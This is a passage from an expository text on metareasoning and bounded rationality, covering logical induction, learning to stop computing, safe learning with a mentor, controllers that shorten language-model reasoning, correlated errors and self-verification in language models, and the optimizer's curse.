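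Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that every logical inductor comes to trust itself in specific ways. An inductor learns what its current probabilities are and learns to defer to its later ones. For example, conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 90%, its current probability for that statement is already at least about 90%. Traders could profit from an inductor that persistently did otherwise. An inductor therefore expects further thought to improve its beliefs, without first having to justify its method at a higher level.

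But these guarantees hold only in the limit. Someone could replace a logical inductor's probabilities for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a limited profit from those days. So the definition doesn't constrain the probability the reasoner gives today. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended this approach from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and estimates the reward of each choice it makes. It also considers *hypotheses*, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and predict its reward. The theory sets two requirements. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards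 on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions.

Suppose the agent expects 0.5 from its usual choice, and a hypothesis repeatedly predicts 0.9 from another option. If tests of that option yield 0.3 on average, the agent may ignore the hypothesis for most decisions, but if they yield 0.9, it has to do about as well as the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such an agent learns to value a bet at its average reward even when the outcome is a mathematical fact that it cannot compute. For example, it would learn to value a bet that pays 1 if a remote digit of π is a 7 at about 0.1, and would usually prefer a guaranteed 0.2.

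The agent never has to prove that its way of choosing is sound, because it relies on which promises have come true. But, as with logical induction, no finite number of mistakes affects the long-run average. The theory also limits how much any one mistake can count, because the lowest possible reward is 0 and another decision always follows. A person who takes a fatal dose of a drug has no later decisions to learn from. If a hypothesis keeps promising a high reward from such a dose, the theory requires the agent to try it, and the definition allows the first trial to be the agent's current decision.

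## Whether the judgment is built in or learned

An agent that could only discover that a dose is fatal by taking it needs someone to tell it beforehand. Yet nobody can tell an agent beforehand how long every calculation will take or how much each one will help. The judgment that an approximation is good enough has several parts, and each can come from a designer or from experience:

| Part of the judgment | What a designer can supply | How an agent can learn it |
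|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | A fixed limit or a precomputed policy | By trying rules on practice problems |
| Estimate of solution quality | A performance profile or an error bound | By comparing its answers with correct ones |
| Cost of time | A deadline or a penalty per second | By observing what delay does |
| Size of possible losses | A utility for each outcome | From people's instructions and choices |
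| Fallback action | A simple, verified action | By practising in a simulator |

When an agent learns its stopping rule from practice, the rule suits the losses and time penalties used to score that practice. If those figures are wrong, more practice only fits the rule more closely to them.

### What a designer can settle in advance

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the next computation can be NP-hard, so it helps if a designer does much of the work once. If a team spends 100 hours on a stopping rule that the agent uses ten million times, that is 0.036 seconds of work per use. Russell and Subramanian credit Russell and Wefald with a general method for precompiling parts of metareasoning, which lets a program quickly estimate how a computation would affect its choice.

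A designer can also set limits that apply from the first decision. The warehouse robot's rule to brake 3.2 metres from an obstacle protects it before it has any experience. A robot that learned its own braking distance might need many collisions to arrive at the same figure, and might still accept a little more risk to save time. A hard limit prevents that trade-off, but it also stays at 3.2 metres when a wet floor requires a longer braking distance, unless someone changes it.

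### Mistakes that an agent cannot learn from

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can make mistakes it can't recover from. Most theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the probabilities, since in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

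A learner usually counts as successful if its average error per decision tends to zero as the number of decisions grows. Suppose an agent takes an avoidable 1% risk at each step of a 10,000-step task, and an avoidable 0.1% risk at each step of a million-step task. Its average error shrinks as the task gets longer, so it meets the standard, but its chance of surviving either task is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore required the *total* avoidable risk to tend to zero.

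Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The agent can do better under two conditions. First, it must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough for an ordinary learner to master when mistakes are harmless. Second, advice must carry over between similar situations. For example, if safety falls by at most 0.01 per unit of difference between two situations, reusing advice from a situation 0.05 units away adds at most 0.05 percentage points of risk. Under these conditions, they constructed an algorithm whose total added risk and rate of asking both tend to zero.

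Whenever the agent asks for help, it takes the mentor's action, so asking is its fallback. Asking also teaches the agent something, which declining to act may not. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, who may be fallible, and someone has to provide a mentor who answers in time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model and reduces the problem to ordinary *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which cases to ask about.

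### What designers do not know

A designer who wanted to build in the whole judgment would have to know how the agent's algorithms behave on the problems it will meet. Tests by Larson and Sandholm and by Svegliato's team showed that a performance profile prepared in advance can be a very inaccurate guide to this behavior.

The agent may also be unfamiliar with its surroundings. Models of how people decide what to think about usually assume that people know the probability of every reward. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) drops this assumption. Its agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each choice, the agent can extend its plan to cover more future possibilities, with a fixed penalty for each extension. The number of possible partial plans grows so quickly that it soon becomes infeasible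 to compute the best metalevel policy directly.

Godara and Alemán proved that in this problem an optimal agent extends its plan only if doing so changes the choice it is about to make. The agent can wait to think about later situations until they arise, and most never will. This makes the best policy much easier to approximate. But their model applies the same penalty to a computation whenever the agent runs it, whereas a driver who puts off choosing an exit until the junction has much less time to think.

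### How much a learned program can lose

In the mail-sorting simulation, the designers knew how accurate each network was. Russell and Subramanian also asked what happens if an agent has to learn its decision procedures and their qualities from experience. It learns one procedure for each running time, estimates how good each is, and arranges them in the order that looks best. They proved that

V(best program) − V(learned program) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

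Here ε is the most by which any learned procedure falls short of the best one with the same running time, and ε_q is the largest error in the estimates of quality. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.04.

Errors in the estimates can cause a loss of twice their size, because the agent may underrate a good procedure and overrate a worse one. Suppose the best possible procedure has a quality of 0.72, the agent's learned version of it has 0.70, and another learned procedure has 0.68. If the agent estimates both learned procedures at 0.69, it may choose the worse one and end up 0.04 below the best possible procedure.

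How much practice does this take? The formula given earlier for estimating a probability is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers outcomes with a wider range. This number of trials is enough for each procedure:

*n* = *R*² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε_q²),

where *R* is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes and δ is the chance that the error exceeds ε_q. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 trials. A machine that sorted one letter a second could do this in under eight hours.

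With 40 procedures, a 1% chance of a bad estimate for each could add up to a 40% chance of at least one. About 45,000 trials per procedure would reduce this to 1%. (The theorem counts only the procedures in the best program. The proof actually needs accurate estimates for every procedure the agent might choose, because a procedure can win its place by being overrated.)

The number of trials grows with the square of *R*, so large losses make this method impractical. If an action can gain 1 or lose 1,000, the same precision takes about 26.5 billion trials, or 840 years at one a second. A method that accounted for how rare the loss was would need fewer trials. If the loss occurred once in a thousand trials, tens of millions would be enough, but tens of thousands of them would end in the loss the agent is trying to avoid.

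The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how long each procedure takes and how likely each deadline is. Russell and Subramanian left learning these to future work. The designer still supplies the utility of every outcome, including that of the reject bin, the mail sorter's fallback.

### Bayesian metalevel policy search

An agent can also learn which single computation to run next. In *Learning to select computations*, Frederick Callaway, Sayan Gul and colleagues introduced *Bayesian metalevel policy search*, which estimates the value of a computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of computing once and then continuing in the best way lies between two limits. It is at least the benefit of running that one computation and then acting, and at most the benefit of perfect information. The method interpolates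 between them:

estimated value = *w*₁ × (benefit of one computation) + *w*₂ × (benefit of knowing everything) + *w*₃ × (benefit of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − *w*₄ × cost.

The first three weights add up to 1. The last is at least 1, and can be larger because one computation may lead to others that also use resources. The agent runs the computation with the highest estimated value and stops when none is positive.

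In the earlier example with a safe option worth 0.7, one sample of the new option had no value by itself, so a myopic agent stopped at once. Perfect information was worth 0.045. If the learned weights are 0.5 on each of these two benefits and 1 on the cost of 0.001, the estimated value of sampling is 0.0215, and the agent samples. This estimate is close to the true value, since the three-sample plan had a net gain of about 0.023.

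To find good weights, the method tries one setting on many practice decisions, records the average score, and uses all the scores so far to pick the next setting to try. The agent does this before it faces any real decision, so a bad setting wastes only computer time. The researchers compared the result with other policies on two kinds of problem, over a range of computing costs:

| Policy | Choosing one of 2–5 options | Planning a path through a tree |
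|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.74 |

The best possible score on the first problem was 0.660. On the tree problem, the researchers could calculate the optimum only for small trees, where the learned policy reached 98.4% of it. On a third problem, deciding when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, the learned policy was at most 5.2% below the optimum and beat the myopic policy by 20% on average.

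The researchers also trained a general-purpose learner, a deep neural network, on the first problem without the ready-made benefits. It did much worse, scoring 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice decisions, while the policy with three free weights needed less than a fifth as many. Much of that policy's success therefore came from what the designers had built in, and learning supplied only the balance between the parts. In the stopping problem, the right balance varied with the penalty for computing. The benefit of perfect information was the better guide when the penalty was low, but the myopic value alone was enough when it was high.

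### Evacuating cities before a tornado

Callaway and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated emergency. A manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run slow weather simulations of one city at a time. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit, so she should evacuate a city if its chance of serious damage is above 5%.

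She starts with an estimate of 10% for each city. After *n* simulations in which a city escapes serious damage, the estimate is 0.1/(1 + *n*). One such result lowers it to 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good, so running only one simulation gains her nothing. Two lower it to 3.3%, where staying is better by a third of the cost of an evacuation. This happens 85.5% of the time, so the average gain from two simulations is 0.285 times that cost. A myopic manager, who considers only the next simulation, would run none and evacuate everyone.

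The learned policy generally made better decisions than one that divided the simulations equally among the cities, and its advantage was largest when simulations were neither very quick nor very slow. If each simulation takes 16 hours, there is time for only one, which cannot change any decision. Choosing the next simulation took a few thousandths of a second. To be cautious, the researchers counted it as 3.6 seconds, which left time for at most one fewer simulation. Equal division is a weak baseline, though, and the table above suggests that the blinkered policy would have been harder to beat.

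The designers set the manager's loss values. If the true loss from failing to evacuate is 200, people should stay only if their city's risk is below 0.5%, which takes 20 reassuring simulations. A policy trained with a loss of 20 would tell them to stay after two. Further training could not reveal the mistake, because the practice scores would be based on the same wrong figure. The method also needs an exact model of what each computation can reveal, and calculating the benefit of perfect information exactly takes exponentially longer as the number of unknown quantities grows.

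### Whether people learn it

Research on people inspired the method. *Learning to select computations* cites several studies from 2015 to 2017 which suggest that people learn from experience how useful different ways of thinking are. They seem to do this at least sometimes by *model-free reinforcement learning*, which means repeating what has worked before without figuring out why. For example, someone who has often caught mistakes by checking sums may come to check them by habit.

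Behaviour that matches an ideal policy is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show where the policy came from. Godara and Alemán's model reproduces several known effects of mental load on how people explore their options, but they point out that such models describe the best way to think and usually ignore how people come to think that way. Evolution or childhood development could have produced the policy, or the person could work it out during the task. If people do learn by repetition, they should judge familiar, frequent problems best, and rare ones, such as whether to evacuate a city, less well.

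### Training a language model to reason less

A language model that reasons before it answers also has to decide when to stop. In an early attempt to teach this, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. For a piece of reasoning *z*, the reward is

ln P(right answer | question, *z*) − ln P(right answer | question) − γ × (length of *z*).

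The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the right answer. The last term subtracts γ for each token of reasoning, and the designer chooses γ. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, 60% after 50 tokens and 80% after 100. If γ is 0.01, the shorter reasoning has a reward of 0.60 and the longer one 0.39. Lowering γ to 0.002 gives the longer reasoning the higher reward, 1.19 compared with 1.00.

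The researchers had the model write four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times. Their main comparison was with STaR, a similar method that keeps any reasoning that leads to the right answer, however long. They trained two Llama models on 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic:

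| Model and method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| 3 billion parameters, value of computation | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| 8 billion parameters, STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| 8 billion parameters, value of computation | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

The new reward clearly shortened the models' reasoning, but the differences in accuracy are within the margins of error. The smaller model learned to adapt, since it halved its reasoning on easy questions (those the original model could answer without reasoning), compared with a reduction of a third under STaR. The larger model shortened its reasoning on easy questions by 36% under both methods, so the new reward taught it to write less in general. On a broader set of questions from outside its training, the larger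 model also wrote less than under STaR, but its accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 40.2% under STaR. De Sabbata and colleagues consider these accuracies similar, and the margins of error overlap.

After training, the model can't calculate the reward, because that requires knowing the right answer. It has only a learned tendency to reason longer on some questions than on others. The designers decided how much to penalize each token and treated all wrong answers alike.

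### A separate controller that learns when to interrupt

Retraining a model changes how it solves problems as well as when it stops. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a small second model to control it. The reasoning model pauses at the end of a paragraph, and the controller reads everything so far. The controller then lets the reasoning continue or instructs the model to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude. It is trained by reinforcement learning on whole attempts, so nobody has to label which interruptions were good.

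The controller raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model used in training from 53.3% to 59.0% on four mathematics and science tests, while reducing the amount of text it generated by 47%. The controller also worked on models it had not been trained with. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 54% less text, and a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed about the same with 46% less text.

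Wen and colleagues argue against setting budgets in advance, because a problem that is trivial for one model may need long reasoning from another. Their results support this only in part. ACTS, a controller that needs a preset token budget, lowered average accuracy on all four models. But DEER, which stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a fixed threshold, slightly raised accuracy on both models they tested it on and cut the text by 25% to 32%. A simple rule can transfer reasonably well between models if it responds to the reasoning in progress.

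Large general-purpose models were poor controllers without special training. GPT-5.6-Luna shortened the reasoning more than the small trained controller did, but it reduced accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 76.4%. Before training, the small controller also shortened reasoning too often. It selected more concise reasoning in 87% of its decisions on the hardest problems. Training mostly taught it when not to intervene, and afterwards it let the reasoning continue in 77% of such decisions.

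The controller's patience depends on the reward its designers chose. A wrong answer scores −1. A right one scores 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than other right answers to the same question. Suppose full-length reasoning would be right 90% of the time and earn no bonus, for an average of 0.8. Stopping early and earning the whole bonus has the same average if the answer is right 72% of the time, because 0.72 × 1.5 − 0.28 = 0.8. The controller can therefore gain by giving up as many as 18 percentage points of accuracy. The table applies this calculation to the five rewards that Wen and colleagues tried:

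| Right answer | Wrong answer | Largest bonus | Break-even accuracy | Tokens on MATH-500 | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 60% | 1,284 | 82.0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 67.5% | 1,553 | 85.8% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 72% | 1,644 | 88.0% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 75% | 1,739 | 88.8% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 77% | 1,921 | 90.8% |

The break-even accuracy correctly ranks the five controllers by length on all five reported tests. Accuracy followed a less regular pattern on the harder tests, and only the controller with the standard reward, in the middle row, beat the uncontrolled model on all five. If a wrong answer scored −1,000, the break-even accuracy would be almost 90%, and the reward would not favor giving up any noticeable accuracy for brevity. The controller cannot learn on its own that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong answer in a mathematics competition.

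### A controller that follows instructions

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a controller without any training. Their Meta-Reasoning Agent directs other copies of a language model, called workers, over long tasks such as writing a proof or reconstructing a program. Written instructions take the controller through four stages:

- *Assess* updates a short summary of what the work has established so far.
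- *Propose* lists possible next steps. It isn't told the remaining budget, so that it doesn't discard expensive ideas too early.
- *Evaluate* weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and picks one.
- *Dispatch* gives the workers their instructions and the earlier results they need, or stops and submits an answer.

The evaluation is a judgment in words, and the controller does not calculate the value of computation. The controller's calls to the language model count towards the same budget as the workers' calls.

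The researchers compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with a Direct Control Agent, which had the same workers and budget but chose each action in a single call after reading the whole history. They used three language models and four benchmarks, with up to 100 calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, which tests program reconstruction. The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by about four points on average. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, it passed 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for the Direct Control Agent and 58.0% for the coding agent Codex.

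Part of this advantage came from making more calls. Direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after using only 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of them with every model. More calls alone would probably not have closed the gap, since direct control with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as the budget grew but its score rose by less than three points. The controller's assessments also helped in some cases. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, the controller's verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time, while the workers' confidence did so only 55% of the time. The comparison changed the stages, the summary and the use of memory at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

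Nobody trained the controller, so it needs no practice problems or reward. Its designers wrote the stages and their instructions, and the user sets the budget. None of the four benchmarks penalizes a wrong answer more than a missing one, so they do not test how the controller would treat a dangerous mistake. The extra deliberation can also use up calls that the workers need. On ProgramBench, with Opus 4.8 and only 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% and direct control scored 62.7%. Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is not always preferable to direct control.

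## How an agent's judgment of its own reasoning goes wrong

Dahal and colleagues' Meta-Reasoning Agent ran on the same language model as the workers whose proofs it assessed. A controller like this can miss a mistake for the same reason the worker made it. More reasoning can help an agent that stopped one step too soon or drew too few samples to notice a disaster, but an agent can also reason at length, check the result, and still badly misjudge how good the result is.

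### Checks that repeat the mistake

Suppose 10% of an agent's answers are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors. Then 1% of all answers are wrong and get through. Now suppose half the errors come from a false belief that the check also relies on. The check misses all of those errors (5% of answers) and a tenth of the rest (0.5%), so 5.5% get through. Adding a second, equally good check would reduce the 1% to 0.1% if the two checks were independent, but would reduce the 5.5% only to 5.05% if the second check shared the false belief.

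An agent can mistake this failure for success. The first check rejects 9% of answers and the second only 4.5%, so an agent that judged its reasoning by how often its answers failed a check would rate it higher under the second.

Software engineers have tried to make checks independent by having different people write several versions of a program and taking the majority's output. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. All 27 ran on the same million test cases, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.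 Some students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180.

Testing can reveal shared errors only if they are fairly common. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion runs. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare.

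Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

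This limits how much an agent gains by consulting several models. If *k* forecasters make errors of equal size with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of the error variance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. At 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%. At 0.2, it reduces it by 32%.

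A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

Partly independent checks are still useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs written by language models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hatton's finding that several versions may be worth having even when their failures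 are not independent.

Models tend to be worse at finding errors in their own answers than in other models' answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced the answer itself, even though the researchers hid where each answer came from. Larger models can have the same weakness. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of two other models.

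Having a model solve a problem again without seeing its first answer often fails to expose an error. When Jin and colleagues tried this on wrong answers, the model repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time. They had more success with a narrower test. Suppose the first answer puts a shadow in the left lung and the second puts it in the right. A fresh copy of the model sees only the image and a neutral question about where the shadow is, and the system keeps the first answer only if this observation supports it. This method reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. But such tests also reject correct answers. A preliminary version overturned 12% of them while catching 24% of wrongly accepted answers.

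Training can also improve a model's judgment of its own reasoning. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models that practised checking their own solutions became much better at it, and could also check other models' solutions.

### Choosing the option that looks best

An agent can overestimate the option it chooses even if its estimates are right on average. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

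Suppose all the options are equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. The winner's estimate is then too high by the following amounts on average:

| Number of options | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

Going from 10 options to 100 raises the highest estimate by about one unit, but the agent gains nothing. An expected rise in the highest estimate is a real gain for an agent with coherent probabilities. An agent that uses raw estimates, however, may keep searching only because the search appears to help.

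More search can also lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose a familiar option is worth exactly 1 and every unfamiliar option is worth 0, but the agent's estimate of each unfamiliar option has a typical error of one unit. If the agent considers one unfamiliar option, there is a 16% chance that it wrongly prefers that option. With 10 unfamiliar options the chance is 82%, and with 100 the agent is almost certain to choose wrongly. The agent also becomes more confident in its choice, because the best-looking of 100 unfamiliar options appears to be worth about 2.5.

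The problem shrinks when the options differ more. If three options have true values one unit apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At two units apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave these overstatements in a correction to their paper, which had reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

A weak verifier can make a large search harmful. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, but 1% of its answers are wrong and get a higher score from the verifier than any correct answer. If the model writes 100 independent answers and submits the one with the highest score, it submits one of these wrong answers about 63% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a weak verifier may select a confidently wrong answer from a larger set.

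Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose true values vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and an estimate *y* has an error with standard deviation *s*. If both are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

μ + *b* × (*y* − μ), where *b* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

As *SAGE* (2026) explains, this barely changes a precise estimate but pulls a very noisy one almost all the way back to the average.

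A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label that reads 50. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Suppose the agent expects such boxes to hold about 48 coins, with a standard deviation of 3. The labels' errors have a standard deviation of about 8, so correcting the labels toward this expectation lowers the 60 to about 49.4, and the agent rightly takes the box with 50. With an assumed standard deviation of 5, the corrected figure would be 51.3, and the agent would still wrongly choose the box labeled 60. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, also note that such corrections are sensitive to these starting assumptions, arguably more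 so after selection.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent has the same expectations for every option, the correction doesn't change how the options rank. It can still affect whether the agent should act. Suppose the highest estimate is 3, the average option is worth 0, *b* is one half, and the fallback is worth 2. The corrected estimate is 1.5, so the agent should take the fallback.

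In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used simulated experiments to compare several corrections for the upward bias in a winning option's estimate, and found that none was best for every purpose. Removing the bias tends to make estimates more variable, and picking the highest uncorrected estimate worked best for choosing between treatments. The agent can also evaluate the winner again with fresh data, but this removes the bias only if the new errors are independent of those that made the option win. A second estimate from the same flawed model may be just as inflated.

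### Measurements that no longer apply

An agent's estimate of its own reliability comes from some set of past problems. Suppose a check always accepts 90% of correct answers. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with and how many of those the check catches:

| Setting | Answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
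|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 10% | 90% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Harder problems | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Harder, and errors less obvious | 50% | 60% | 35% | 31% |
| Harder, and errors well hidden | 50% | 20% | 15% | 47% |

In the second row, the check works as well as it did in the original tests, but an accepted answer is about eight times as likely to be wrong. In the last row, the check rejects fewer answers than it did originally, so an agent that watched only the rejection rate might conclude that its reasoning had improved.

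A model's ability to detect errors can drop sharply from one subject to another. Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. A model that had measured this ability on everyday photographs would have greatly overestimated its ability to catch wrong medical answers.

Improving the reasoner can also make an old measurement of how many errors the checker catches invalid. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as checkers of answers from 15 models. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while strong models carried an early mistake through a consistent argument. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of problems and a checker catches 80% of its errors, so it misses wrong answers on 4% of problems. A better model is wrong on only 5%, but the checker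 catches just 30% of its errors. An agent that still relies on the 80% rate might expect the checker to miss wrong answers on 1% of problems, when the actual figure is 3.5%.

The remedy is to measure again in the new setting, using problems with known answers. A hundred accepted answers are enough to reveal an error rate of 31%, but probably not a rise in the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand, because nine times out of ten the sample would contain no disaster.

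### Possibilities outside the model

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot store an exact model of that world. The true model is then not among the agent's hypotheses, so many theoretical guarantees no longer hold.

When its predictions fail, an agent has to decide whether to look for new kinds of explanation. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision in a small artificial world. A learner sees numbers from 1 to 16, each labelled yes or no, and predicts later labels. Under the rules it is familiar with, every number from some threshold upwards is a yes. In some cases the true rule is richer, and only numbers between two limits are a yes. Random noise flips 8% of labels, single numbers can be exceptions, and the familiar rule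 can change partway through. The learner can wait, record an exception, or accept a penalty to consider the richer rules.

Suppose the rule "yes from 4 upwards" fits every observation except two at the number 15, which were both no, and the learner has never seen 16. The richer kind of rule has a probability of 71%, and an exception at 15 has a probability of 21%. The best response also depends on how much effort it takes to consider richer rules, how many predictions remain and which number comes next. Waiting to see the label can be best if the next number is 16, because the two explanations predict different labels for it, but it is useless if the next number is 2, where they predict the same label.

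A simplified formula gives the value of considering the richer rules now instead of never:

*H* × [*p* × Δ − (1 − *p*) × δ] − price.

*H* is the number of predictions left, *p* is the probability that the richer rules are needed, Δ is the loss per prediction from ignoring them when they are needed, and δ is the loss per prediction from considering them when they are not. If *p* is 0.71, Δ is 0.3, δ is 0.05 and the fixed penalty for considering the richer rules is 4, considering them reduces the expected loss by about 0.2 per prediction before the penalty. The total reduction exceeds the penalty with 30 predictions left but not with 10, so the richer rules are worth considering only in the first case.

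The ideal policy can do this calculation because its designers specified that richer rules exist and how common they are. If an agent's model leaves those rules out, *p* is zero and the formula never favors expanding, however little effort that takes and however carefully the agent calculates.

Training can produce almost the same blindness. Li and colleagues trained small neural networks in a world where a quarter of the cases had richer rules, then trained them further without any such cases. The probability the networks implicitly assigned to richer rules fell from 25% to about one in 25 million. In 40-step tests, they adopted a richer rule seven steps later than an ideal learner that knew how common such rules were. Brief retraining on the original mix reversed the effect.

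Li and colleagues also tested thirteen versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In more than half of the cases where the ideal policy would expand, the models' predictions had already moved towards the richer rule, yet ten of the thirteen never chose to expand in those cases. When the researchers gave the models the gain from expanding, most responded to that figure but not to the price or the number of predictions left. Three models that could reason before answering responded sensibly to all of these. When given only the observations, just one of the three finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain. These models and their task were small, so larger models may do better.

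An agent can sometimes detect that its model is missing something without knowing what. Li and colleagues describe a test that compares the best familiar rule with a crude *catch-all* predictor, which assumes no rule and counts the labels it has seen for each number. If one of the familiar rules is true, there is at most a 5% chance that the catch-all will ever give the observed labels 20 times the probability that the best familiar rule gives them. An agent that sees this happen has good reason to doubt that any of its familiar rules is true.

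The test requires observations that the familiar rules fail to explain. The designers of Castle Bravo had no such observations from the bomb until it exploded. Ord and colleagues' allowance for a flawed argument does not require them, but its size has to come from outside the model.

### Small errors over many steps

An error that is acceptable in one step may be unacceptable over a long plan. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most ε. Over *t* steps, its error can grow to

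1 − (1 − ε)^*t*.

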